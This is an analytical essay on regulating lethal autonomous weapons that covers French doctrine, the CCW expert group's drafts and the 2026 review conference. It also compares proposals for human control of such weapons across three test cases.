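An inspector could learn something about a drone's autonomy from its parts. A drone with a camera and a capable computer might be able to recognise targets, and if it has no antenna or other link, nobody can stop a strike after launch. But a drone with an antenna may still attack without human approval. The computer is weak evidence, because a Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars and also runs ordinary civilian robots. The Insider reports that Nvidia cannot track each one through resellers. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium enrichment, but autonomy leaves no comparable material to measure.

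The inspector would learn more from the software. They could take its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it with the fingerprint of the approved version. But this only verifies the version installed on the day of the inspection. In Ukraine, opponents take about six weeks on average to counter a new technology, according to Le Gleut and colleagues, so an army has to update its drones constantly. It would also be reluctant to show foreigners software that reveals which vehicles its drones recognise, and therefore how to fool the drones.

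Records of each attack could show a national investigator who approved it and when. But an army that broke the rules would control its own records, and some would be destroyed with the drone. Ukrainian experts could read the computer from Zaporizhzhia because nobody had encrypted it, but encrypting the next version would be easy.

A physical lock is easier to verify. A drone's firing circuit could be built to need a new radio code for every strike, and removing that requirement would take a workshop and some time. But the drone would be useless under heavy jamming, which is where an army most wants one. A timer that disarms the warhead after forty minutes needs no radio, and an inspector can test it with a stopwatch. Time is probably the easiest limit to check in a French mission framework, while human approval, which the framework does not require, would be among the hardest.

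France's own reviewers can verify the distinction much more easily than a foreign inspector, because they can examine the code and order tests. The distinction can therefore work as a national rule even if inspectors could not verify it under a treaty.

### Limits that work without a link

Senator Le Gleut and colleagues think the greater danger is that France will hold back. They argue that its forces must be able to face threats that act faster than people can react, and they cite the ethics committee's expectation that mass attacks will force armies to automate more. Several of their witnesses warned against adding restrictions that less scrupulous rivals would ignore. Their argument is hard to dispute for a ship facing eight missiles. It is less convincing for case B, because an army can usually wait to attack a tank in a valley, or use a weapon that somebody can recall.

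On the senators' account, the limits an operator set before launch still bind the weapon when contact is lost and nobody can intervene. This is the best defence of the French line under jamming, but some limits are more reliable than others.

The time limit survives jamming best, because a clock needs no signal. An area limit depends on the weapon's estimate of its own position, and the jammer that cuts the radio often blocks satellite navigation too. If that estimate drifts by 2 per cent of the distance flown, it will be 600 metres out after 30 kilometres. Case B's search area is only about 3.2 kilometres across, so the munition could attack well outside it without its computer registering a violation. Matching the ground with stored images reduces the drift, but snow or shelling can change how the ground looks. The limit on targets depends on how well the recognition software works, and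 Kokhanovskyi's quadcopters, if they worked as he described, had hardly any limit on targets.

Large numbers make errors in the limits more serious. If one officer draws the area over the wrong village and copies that framework to 1,000 munitions, they all receive the same mistake, whereas 1,000 pilots choosing their own targets would make different mistakes. An army with many weapons will also tolerate more errors. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that an error rate of 25 per cent hardly matters to an attacker with enough cheap weapons. At that rate, 1,000 munitions would still make 750 correct strikes. On an empty stretch of front, many of the other 250 might hit bushes and wrecks, but in a town they would hit cars and houses. The French definition sets no maximum error rate, so both attacks could use weapons from the permitted class.

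Some of the senators' witnesses compared autonomous weapons with anti-personnel mines, which most states have banned. Le Gleut and colleagues found the comparison unconvincing because no treaty prohibits autonomous weapons as such. That describes current law, but no treaty banned all anti-personnel mines until 1997 either. The more useful difference is how long the weapons stay active. A minefield covers a fixed area, but an ordinary mine has no time limit and can kill a farmer decades after the soldiers who laid it have left. A munition that reliably disarms itself after forty minutes cannot do that, even if nobody can reach it by radio.

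## What have states made of the distinction in the UN talks?

States have mostly left the distinction out of the texts they negotiate in Geneva. The drafts of 2025 and 2026 describe one broad class of lethal autonomous weapon, which includes the munition in case B, and they add few prohibitions to those already in the law of war. The main French condition, that a weapon must not rewrite its own mission, remains in the drafts as one of several safeguards. In November 2026 the parties to the CCW gave themselves two more years to turn these drafts into an instrument, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

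### From a French presidency to eleven principles

France chaired the CCW's annual meeting in November 2013, where its ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, secured a mandate to discuss "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). This wording let governments discuss LAWS without agreeing whether any existed. Simon-Michel then chaired the first informal meeting of experts in May 2014. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups that began its work in 2013, asked for a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons. It used the term for any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, a much larger class than the one France later renounced under the same name.

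A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over the talks in 2017, and in 2019 the parties endorsed its eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, people stay responsible because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and states should review new weapons and guard against hacking and theft. None of the eleven sorts weapons by their degree of autonomy, and none requires a person to control an attack. The closest to such a requirement is a principle on "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. Both a commander who sets limits before launch and a programmer who writes the code interact with the weapon, so the principle excludes almost nothing, which helps explain why Russia and the United States could accept it.

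### What belongs in the first tier?

In July 2022, France and six European partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and Norway, proposed the two-tier approach to the GGE. States would outlaw fully autonomous lethal weapons that work completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They would regulate all other autonomous weapons, mainly by ensuring appropriate human control and reducing risks.

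Two years later France described the first tier differently. Its *Working Paper* (2024) asks states to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons "that cannot be used in accordance with international humanitarian law". France considers these to be the "fully" autonomous systems, which act without any form of human subordination.

The two descriptions do not cover the same weapons. A munition might have fixed limits but software that misidentifies half of all buses as tanks. It never leaves its mission framework, so it is not fully autonomous, yet no commander could lawfully release it over a town. Another munition might be able to widen its own search area, and a navy might launch it at enemy warships in an otherwise empty stretch of ocean. French doctrine would forbid this munition, although every strike it could make might be lawful.

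The legal test covers bad weapons whatever their degree of autonomy, and nobody has to define "fully". But a ban on unlawful weapons adds little to existing law, and it may catch fewer weapons than it seems to. The munition that confuses buses with tanks has a lawful use in a desert without buses, so its maker can argue that it is not *incapable* of lawful use. The test also doesn't address the French ethics committee's first concern, obedience to the chain of command, and it is harder to apply. An engineer can check whether a munition's software can overwrite its stored search area, but a lawyer trying to show that a weapon has no lawful use has to consider every place where an army might send it.

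A third version of the first tier would ban weapons that lack human control. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the experts' draft of November 2024 prohibited the use of LAWS that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". This ban would have covered how an army uses a weapon as well as its design, so the munition in case B might have been lawful with a forty-minute limit and forbidden with a one-week limit. By December 2025 the draft no longer contained the ban. It stated only that such control "is needed", followed by measures that states "should" take. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the new wording did not make clear that a lack of control warrants a prohibition.

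Campaigners accept the two tiers but disagree with France about which weapons belong in the first. Article 36 (2025) read the proposed rules on control as a two-tier structure, and in September 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) praised the draft's structure of prohibitions and regulations.

### One broad class of weapon

All these drafts are versions of the "rolling text", which the GGE's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced in 2024 and kept revising. The group's mandate was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The experts could therefore draft what a treaty might contain without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty.

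The version of 12 May 2025 used the broad definition that the French deputies' resolution starts from, which covers weapons that select and engage a target without human intervention. It did not separate fully from partially autonomous weapons, and it based its main prohibitions on the law of war. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025, 42 countries declared this version a sufficient basis for negotiations. Others still disputed the opening definition. The chair revised it on 3 September and suggested more changes the next day, according to the list in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

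The chair changed the definition again in December, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. A LAWS now had to be able to "identify" a target as well as select and engage it. Some delegations worried that the definition would cover fewer weapons, presumably because it could exclude a weapon if a person did part of the identifying in advance. He therefore added a sentence, which appears in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), saying that a system still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

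Because of that sentence, the draft treats the munition in case B as a LAWS, even though the commander chose the model of tank, the area and the time. In 2019 French diplomats had asked other states to use the term only for fully autonomous weapons, which would have excluded this munition.

The July 2024 draft covered weapons that need only nominal human input after activation, and Article 36 (2024) supported this as a way to close loopholes. The December 2025 draft dropped that wording. If a drone shows its operator a box marked "attack?" and the operator always clicks yes within seconds, the drone's maker can now argue that a human intervenes and that the rules for LAWS do not apply.

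The final version, from September 2026, brings the definition close to the American one. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told the experts just before they adopted it that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do. He said it excludes attacks on a "specific group of targets" determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. It includes a weapon that is given a class of targets and itself determines which objects to attack.

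The definition has the same weakness as the US directive, which separates its classes in nearly the same way. The munition in case B seems to move in or out of the class depending on how the commander words the order, even though its capabilities stay the same. The chair asked delegations to read the two sentences "together and consistently", but did not say which prevails when they conflict.

Ordinary fire-and-forget missiles probably fall outside the definition. The final text does not cover cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the moment of the strike, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). France therefore does not need a "partially autonomous" class to keep these missiles out of a treaty based on this text.

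### What became of the French condition

The prohibitions in the December 2025 draft apply whether or not a weapon can change its own orders. The draft prohibits the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war. It also prohibits using LAWS to attack civilians, or when the weapons' effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances.

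That condition appears further down the GGE on LAWS draft, in a list of measures for keeping human control. Under the draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" change its own mission parameters, for instance by learning in real time, unless a human intervenes. This is close to guideline G6 of the French ethics committee, but the draft adds the words "should" and "significantly". If a munition is set to search ten square kilometres and searches fifteen, it breaches G6. Under the UN draft, someone has to decide whether the extra five are significant. However, the draft is clearer about learning than the French opinion is. If the munition in case B retrained its target recognition in flight and began to attack tractors under nets, it would be hard to argue that its mission parameters had not changed.

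Most of the other measures also suit case B. Under them, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. States should also be able to deactivate the weapon "and/or" fit it with a way to destroy or disable itself, so a forty-minute timer would be enough without a radio link.

ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) notes that earlier versions limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. French doctrine has no such restriction. A tank is always a military object, unlike a bus, which may carry soldiers in the morning and only civilians by the afternoon. The restriction would have allowed the munition in case B but not the Russian drone that apparently searched for propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, because petrol stations are civilian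 unless an army is using them. The draft of July 2026 no longer included the restriction.

The experts made further cuts in the last days of their mandate. They officially finished on Friday 4 September 2026, but they had stopped the clock and actually ended early the next morning. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to provisions with wide support. The final version left out:

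- references to the design and development of weapons
- ethical considerations
- international law other than the law of war
- the demand that weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

The last item had already been dropped once, in December, and was back by July. In *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, Yu (2026) relays an anonymously sourced press report that American and Russian diplomats removed the phrase "predictable and reliable" during the final 15 hours. Human Rights Watch names the same two countries, which makes the report more believable. The deletion matters because recognition software can do well in tests and then fail in snow for reasons its engineers cannot explain. A rule on predictability would have given a reviewer a direct reason to refuse such a weapon. Without it, the reviewer has to show that the weapon cannot be used lawfully.

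The measure about mission parameters seems to have remained in the text, since Türkiye put its own interpretation of that paragraph on record. Türkiye says the paragraph allows weapons to act autonomously within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. A French officer could define a partially autonomous weapon in almost the same words.

### The words around "control"

Campaigners have demanded "meaningful human control" since Article 36 began to promote the phrase in 2013. "Meaningful" suggests a minimum, so clicking a button without thinking would not count. France and its European partners prefer the more flexible "appropriate", and the United States wants "judgment" instead of "control". The chair's drafts combined these in "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which includes both nouns but does not commit states to a fixed amount of either.

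In September 2026 the wording became "control and human judgment". According to a second United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Without that clarification, the new word order would be a loss, because a munition's own software also "controls" it by turning it back at the edge of the search area.

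The table applies each phrase to the munition in case B and to an officer who approves every target within seconds. The entries are inferences because no state has published such a test.

| Wording | Main backers | Case B: munition nobody can recall | Officer who approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Campaigners and many supporters of a treaty | Doubtful, even with tight limits | Fails |
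| Appropriate human control | France and European partners | Passes if limits are tight | No clear minimum |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | United States | Passes if the commander judged the attack beforehand | Doubtful, if the officer exercised no judgment |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | The chair's drafts until September 2026 | Passes with limits and a self-destruct timer | Doubtful, because states should also reduce automation bias |
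| Control and human judgment | The report of September 2026 | Probably passes | Doubtful, for the same reason |

The choice of adjective for human control, such as "meaningful" or "appropriate", matters less than the length of the dispute suggests. Russia opposes new rules, but its delegate still called human control important for compliance with the law of war in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September. He wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. Türkiye accepted "control and human judgment" on the understanding that the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control. Human Rights Watch also told the experts in January that the substance matters more than the term. The wording around the adjective has more effect. A ban on weapons without "appropriate"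 control would restrict armies more than advice to keep "meaningful" control, provided that somebody other than the army decides what is appropriate.

### A vote in New York and a long night in Geneva

By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties. But the CCW works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

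The UN General Assembly votes by majority. On 29 October its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on LAWS. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The word "instrument" probably attracted votes, because governments that wanted only a voluntary code could also support the resolution.

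The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several competing plans, which 日本時事新聞 summarises. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. CCW protocols are binding and cover particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a protocol by 2028. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could apply such a document at once and revise it as technology changed, that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia had argued much the same about new limits at the preparatory meeting.

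Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank during the last night. He plainly favours a treaty, but news agencies and the final document agree with him on the outcome:

1. On Friday afternoon the proposal was to negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room could explain.
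2. It became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the same without the presumption.
3. At about two on Saturday morning the screen showed an offer to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".
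4. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The conference endorsed the September elements and told the GGE to write an instrument on that basis, again by consensus and without prejudging its nature. This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only the instrument's elements. The experts will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028. Their report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. But Russia or the United States can still block a recommendation they dislike.

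The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the next stage should be to work out which weapons the law of war forbids and which are "not forbidden but can be regulated" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). This is still a two-tier approach, but it divides weapons by legality instead of full autonomy. Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward, while Human Rights Watch called it disappointing and the ICRC spoke of a missed opportunity.

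France was neither among the five countries that voted against the October resolution nor among the seven that wanted a protocol within a year. It is hard to know how far the French delegation pressed for its own distinction, because delegates did the decisive bargaining behind closed doors and the public accounts concentrate on Russia, the United States and the supporters of a treaty. Press coverage did use the term "fully autonomous". Swissinfo, quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), wrote that nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which it described as able to kill without a human giving the final order to fire. A ban in those words would cover case B, which France permits.

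### Would a narrow ban have won over the major powers?

Campaigners object that banning only what France calls fully autonomous weapons would not require any army to give anything up. If the ban had been in force in 2026, Russia could have gone on using the V2U, and any army could have bought the munition in case B. Stop Killer Robots (2025) therefore urged the experts to keep a broad definition and to write both the prohibitions and the obligations for the whole class of weapons it covers.

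The diplomats answer that states will not ban weapons they already use, so only a narrow prohibition could include the countries that matter. France makes a related argument for the CCW in its 2024 paper, calling the convention the only forum where states can propose measures that are universally accepted and that the countries likely to develop LAWS will therefore carry out.

The events of November give this answer little support. Russia reportedly refused to mention prohibitions of any kind, before anyone had settled what they would cover. According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The United States opposed a binding text in principle, so it did not ask for a narrower ban either. China seems the most likely of the three to accept a narrow ban, because it has supported one on the use of fully autonomous weapons since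 2018. Nobody put the French line to the conference on its own, and a government that publicly refuses a broad treaty may accept a narrow one later. But so far the narrowness of the proposal has not brought the United States or Russia any closer to accepting it.

Consensus also achieves less than the French argument implies, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. By May 2026, 111 of the 128 parties to the CCW had joined the protocol on blinding lasers. The United States could use its veto to weaken a protocol on autonomous weapons, let others adopt it, and then stay out. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW, like the one on anti-personnel mines, would avoid the veto, but it would probably bind France and not Russia, which is what the French senators fear.

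The campaigners' objection is strongest against a narrow ban with no other rules alongside it, and France has always proposed a second tier. Binding limits on targets, area and time in that tier would restrict weapons that armies already own, and it would then matter much less that the ban covered almost no weapons. But the 2024 paper leaves the second tier to "national measures", so each government would decide for itself how tightly to limit the munition in case B.

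## Would a rule built on human control work better than one built on degrees of autonomy?

A rule built on human control would probably protect people better than the French line does, but only if it contains limits and duties that someone can check. Requiring only "meaningful" control would leave as much room for argument as the word "fully" does. The main proposals differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests. Most would allow the ship-defence gun in case A, but they are split over the munition in case B. Several also cover the software-proposed strike in case C, which French doctrine leaves out.

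### How much must a commander know?

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a critique of British policy. Ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control. But a military doctrine note of 2011 described it as a small technical step to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the strength of its own sensors, and thought that this could be legal. The campaign group concluded that the promise meant little until someone said what control consists of. It proposed three requirements for each individual attack:

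- The people who plan and carry out the attack have adequate information about the area, the aims, the likely effects and the reason why anyone or anything has suggested a particular object as a target.
- A person takes a positive action to start the attack.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

Case C fails the first requirement, because an officer who doesn't know why the software flagged a building lacks the information to approve a strike on it. Case B probably fails it too. Article 36 expected that people would always set some parameters for an autonomous weapon's mission, but called this alone "clearly not sufficient". A French commander must also assess the situation before launch, which supplies some of the missing information but none about the particular tank.

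The paper did not specify how large an "individual attack" may be. It accepted that one attack can include several objects, but said control would stop being meaningful if a weapon carried out several attacks that each needed fresh consideration. One munition sent after one tank is presumably a single attack, and a thousand munitions searching a province for a week are not, but the paper gave no way to classify the cases in between. Others soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), asked whether people then meant control over the weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. A ship's crew that can switch off its gun controls the weapon, but may not control any single shot.

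Some campaigners used "meaningful human control" to define the weapons they wanted to ban. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defines fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Under that definition, banning fully autonomous weapons and requiring meaningful human control are the same rule. The two differ only if "fully" is used in the French sense, which depends on whether a weapon can rewrite its orders.

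The strictest early version of such a rule came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics. In 2014 it asked that a commander have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, the ability to react to any change and a means of aborting the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, objected that people who fired catapults had no such awareness and could not call back a stone once it was thrown. If commanders have hardly ever had this kind of control in war, its absence does not distinguish autonomous weapons from earlier ones.

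They also described the opposite extreme, a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on. That person fires every shot and controls nothing. To find a standard between the two, they looked at how armed forces already use weapons and drew out three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
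3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the operators have trained with it, so that they can control it effectively.

A fire-and-forget missile meets this standard because a trained operator knows how it will behave after launch. The supervised defensive systems that at least 30 countries had by then also meet it. Case B can meet it too if the commander knows enough about the valley to judge every strike that might occur there.

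This standard is workable but biased toward current practice, because Horowitz and Scharre began with weapons that few people object to and required the definition to fit them. The definition can therefore hardly show that current practice is too lax. They also did not settle whether meaningful control is a new legal requirement or only a way of complying with existing ones. CNAS (2015), the think tank that published the paper, told states in Geneva that its analysis left open whether the concept was useful or necessary. Meaningful control adds little to the law if it only means compliance, but as a separate requirement it could forbid a weapon that breaks no other rule, and its supporters would have to say what harm that would prevent. Their best answer is accountability. Horowitz and Scharre cite the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as a real case of a failure for which perhaps nobody would be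 held accountable.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, approached the problem through theories of free will. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argue that people can be responsible for what they do even if everything they do has a cause. Roughly, a person controls an action when the process behind it is the person's own and responds to reasons. In this sense, a driver who doesn't see a child in the road but would have stopped if he had is in control of his car, unlike a driver having a seizure.

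For machines, this becomes two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Tracing requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it.

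Neither condition requires anyone to watch the attack. Suppose the munition in case B finds a tank whose crew is climbing out with raised hands. The commander would want to spare them, as the law requires, but the munition compares only the hull and turret with its stored profile, so it dives. It does what it was programmed to do but fails to track the commander's reason for sparing the crew. A more advanced munition that recognised the surrender and turned away would be more autonomous in the everyday sense and, on this account, under better control, but France would put both munitions in the same class.

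Tracing is the harder condition for case C to meet. An officer gives the approval, but one who does not know what the program's score measures is unlikely to count as the person who understands the system that tracing requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being in the loop is not enough, because a person there may lack information, influence the wrong part of the process or not understand what the machine can do. The last of these problems describes the Patriot crews fairly well.

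The account is weaker on whose reasons count. A commander may want speed, a lawyer may want caution, and a programmer may want a low rate of missed targets. A munition cannot follow all of these reasons when they conflict. The word "moral" presumably rules out a weapon that faithfully carries out a commander's wish to massacre a village, but then someone other than the commander has to decide which reasons are relevant.

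### What the Red Cross would ban

A 2020 study by the Red Cross and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI offered a more practical way to think about control. According to a passage quoted by Verdict, autonomy puts "more distance in time, space and understanding" between a decision to use force and its consequences. For a ship's gun, the distance is a few seconds and a couple of kilometres, and the crew knows roughly what is coming. In case B, it is up to forty minutes and ten square kilometres, and nobody sees the target. The study proposed keeping that distance short by combining limits on the weapon, control of its surroundings and human supervision. Grounded Curiosity concludes that armies may have to build such weapons to work at human speed, giving up part of their appeal.

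Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's university, proposes a similar test based on time, geography and "discernment", which presumably means how well the weapon tells its targets from everything else.

In May 2021 the Red Cross turned its analysis into recommendations for a treaty. Until then it had left open whether the limits should be binding. ICRC (2021) called for two bans, the first on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and the second on autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people. States would regulate all the others through a combination of limits:

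- on the type of target, for instance only objects that are military by nature
- on how long, how widely and on what scale the weapon operates
- on the situation, for instance only where no civilians are present
- on the human role, with effective supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

ICRC (2026) repeated the two bans and the limits in March 2026. It compared them to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which renounced certain exploding bullets before armies had used them widely.

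In 2021 the Red Cross could say that careful armies already behaved much as the proposal would require. Most autonomous weapons ran in autonomous mode only briefly, many stayed in one place, and almost all had a human supervisor. Apart from mines, it knew of none in use against people. The Molniya strike on Zaporizhzhia and the trials by both sides in Ukraine have made that description out of date. Existing practice now supports the proposal less, and there are more uses for it to prevent.

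The ICRC also has a good reply to the claim that machines may obey the law better than frightened soldiers. It argues that a person launches the weapon either way, so the fair comparison is between people who attack targets they have chosen and people who attack targets they have not chosen. This argument works well against case B when the army could send a piloted drone instead, but less well when the real alternative is to shell the whole valley or let a missile hit the ship.

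The ban on targeting people produces an odd result in case B. A munition that destroys a tank and kills the crew inside is restricted but not banned, because its target is an object, yet the same munition would be illegal if it attacked a soldier standing beside the tank. This is partly because software can tell a tank from a tractor more easily than a fighter from a farmer. Lundgren and Wood also think that attacking only vehicles and equipment simplifies the moral and legal questions. But the ban still allows the crew to be killed, so it protects people mainly from being misidentified and much less from being killed without anyone having considered them.

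### A strict default with exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, gave up on a single standard for every weapon. They want people to keep three roles in any attack: to catch the machine's mistakes, to be answerable under criminal law, and to be the ones who decide about life and death. How much control that takes depends on the target, the place and the way the weapon works. They adapted a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

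| Level | What the program does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing in choosing the target | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which to attack |
| 3 | Selects the target | Must approve before the attack |
| 4 | Selects and attacks | Supervises and can abort |
| 5 | Selects and attacks according to the mission goals | Nothing after launch |

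Levels 1 and 2 are the default for every weapon, but states could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. Level 3 could cover planned targets, where the operator only confirms that nothing has changed, and attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert. Level 4 might be acceptable only for defence against objects. Level 5 is excluded unless the limits of space and time are so tight that the choice of target can still be reliably traced to a person.

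Amoroso and Tamburrini's own examples show how strict their rule is. They put a missile that locks on to a target chosen beforehand at level 1, and they also count a salvo fired at one identified line of tanks as a human choice of target. The Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that can circle for up to nine hours in search of radars, troubles them because an enemy could move a radar next to a school in the meantime. Britain's Brimstone missile can search a "kill box" that its operator has drawn. They call it a borderline case because it doesn't loiter, so the operator must already believe that there are targets in the box. They still wouldn't exempt it, because the missile picks the target. They add that an earlier version worked only in this mode, and that the Royal Air Force found it incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan and asked for one that let a person choose the target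 with a laser.

The munition in case B circles for forty minutes, so if the Brimstone fails, case B certainly does.

Amoroso and Tamburrini see the default as the main difference between their proposal and the Red Cross's. Under the Red Cross proposal, a new type of weapon that falls under neither ban is lawful within limits. Under theirs, it must stay at level 1 or 2 until other states agree otherwise. That puts the burden of proof on the army that wants the weapon, which is attractive when nobody knows what weapons will exist in ten years. But a government would also have to describe a new defence to its rivals and get their consent before using it at level 4. The CCW's record with consensus suggests that few exceptions would be approved and that states with large arsenals would not join.

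### Two proposals from 2026

Hepworth and colleagues, who work at Australian universities and RAND Australia, would replace "control" with "meaningful human command". They argue that control depends on a working link and someone with time to intervene, and that an enemy will try to deny both. Their alternative is modelled on the way many Western armies delegate. A commander states the purpose of a mission, the result wanted and the limits, and a subordinate, which may be a machine, decides how to achieve that result.

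The authors' only worked example is fictional and involves no attack. A commander sends an uncrewed vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital, and tells it to report back if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle requests guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander later learns what happened and approves. The authors regard this as disciplined initiative in the service of the commander's intent.

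Most people would agree when there is a stretcher on board. But the same reasoning in the munition from case B would produce exactly the weapon that France forbids. If a tank drove 200 metres beyond the search area while the link was dead, the munition would relax the limit to serve the commander's aim of stopping enemy armour.

Armies give human subordinates this freedom because the subordinates have years of shared training, know the law and can go to prison for breaking it. The authors accept that mutual trust does not carry over to machines, and propose "functional confidence" within certified bounds instead. They also acknowledge that researchers have measured shared understanding only on the human side, mostly with questionnaires, and have not defined it for the machine. Their model usefully describes how responsible delegation might work when links fail, but as a rule for weapons it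 needs something like the French ban added. An earlier version by Kate Devitt, which they cite, comes closer to such a rule. It has commanders specify in advance which bounded actions a machine may take in which circumstances, an idea borrowed from the directives that patients write in case they lose consciousness.

Lundgren and Wood would keep definitions but stop looking for a single one. Their base definition covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. They then add modules for whatever a given rule is about, such as which functions run autonomously, the type of target, swarming, or whether the weapon learns while in use.

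France could use this definition to drop the term "fully autonomous" and say that it forbids autonomous weapons able to change their own targets, area or time limits beyond what a person has approved. A rule about attacks on people would use a different module. The phrase "if properly functioning" in the base definition would also help, since a munition that strays because of a broken sensor would still count as a permitted weapon that had malfunctioned.

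But the framework does not settle any of the test cases, because Lundgren and Wood deliberately take no position on what states should allow. One of its modules is "autonomy of level n", and there is no agreed scale for those levels. A choice of modules also gives diplomats more places to hide an exemption. Lundgren and Wood ask everyone involved to be open about the political aims behind the definitions they prefer, which has not been the practice in Geneva.

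### The rival rules on the three cases

Most of the entries below are inferences, because the authors did not discuss these exact cases.

| Rule | A: ship-defence gun | B: munition nobody can recall | C: strike on a target that software proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| French line | Permitted | Permitted | Outside the scheme |
| Article 36's three requirements | Unclear, since nobody starts each attack | Probably refused | Refused if officers don't know why the software chose the target |
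| Horowitz and Scharre's components | Passes | Passes if the commander can judge every likely strike | Fails if the officer merely clicks |
| Tracking and tracing | Passes over open sea, doubtful near airliners | Doubtful, since it cannot respond to a surrender | Fails if nobody responsible understands the software |
| Red Cross bans and limits | Allowed within limits | Allowed at most where there are no civilians, and then without the supervision it should have | Not covered |
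| Strict default with exceptions | Allowed by agreement, against uncrewed targets | Refused | Depends on whether the officer chooses or only approves |
| Meaningful human command | Passes | Passes | Passes if a commander sets the aim and the limits |

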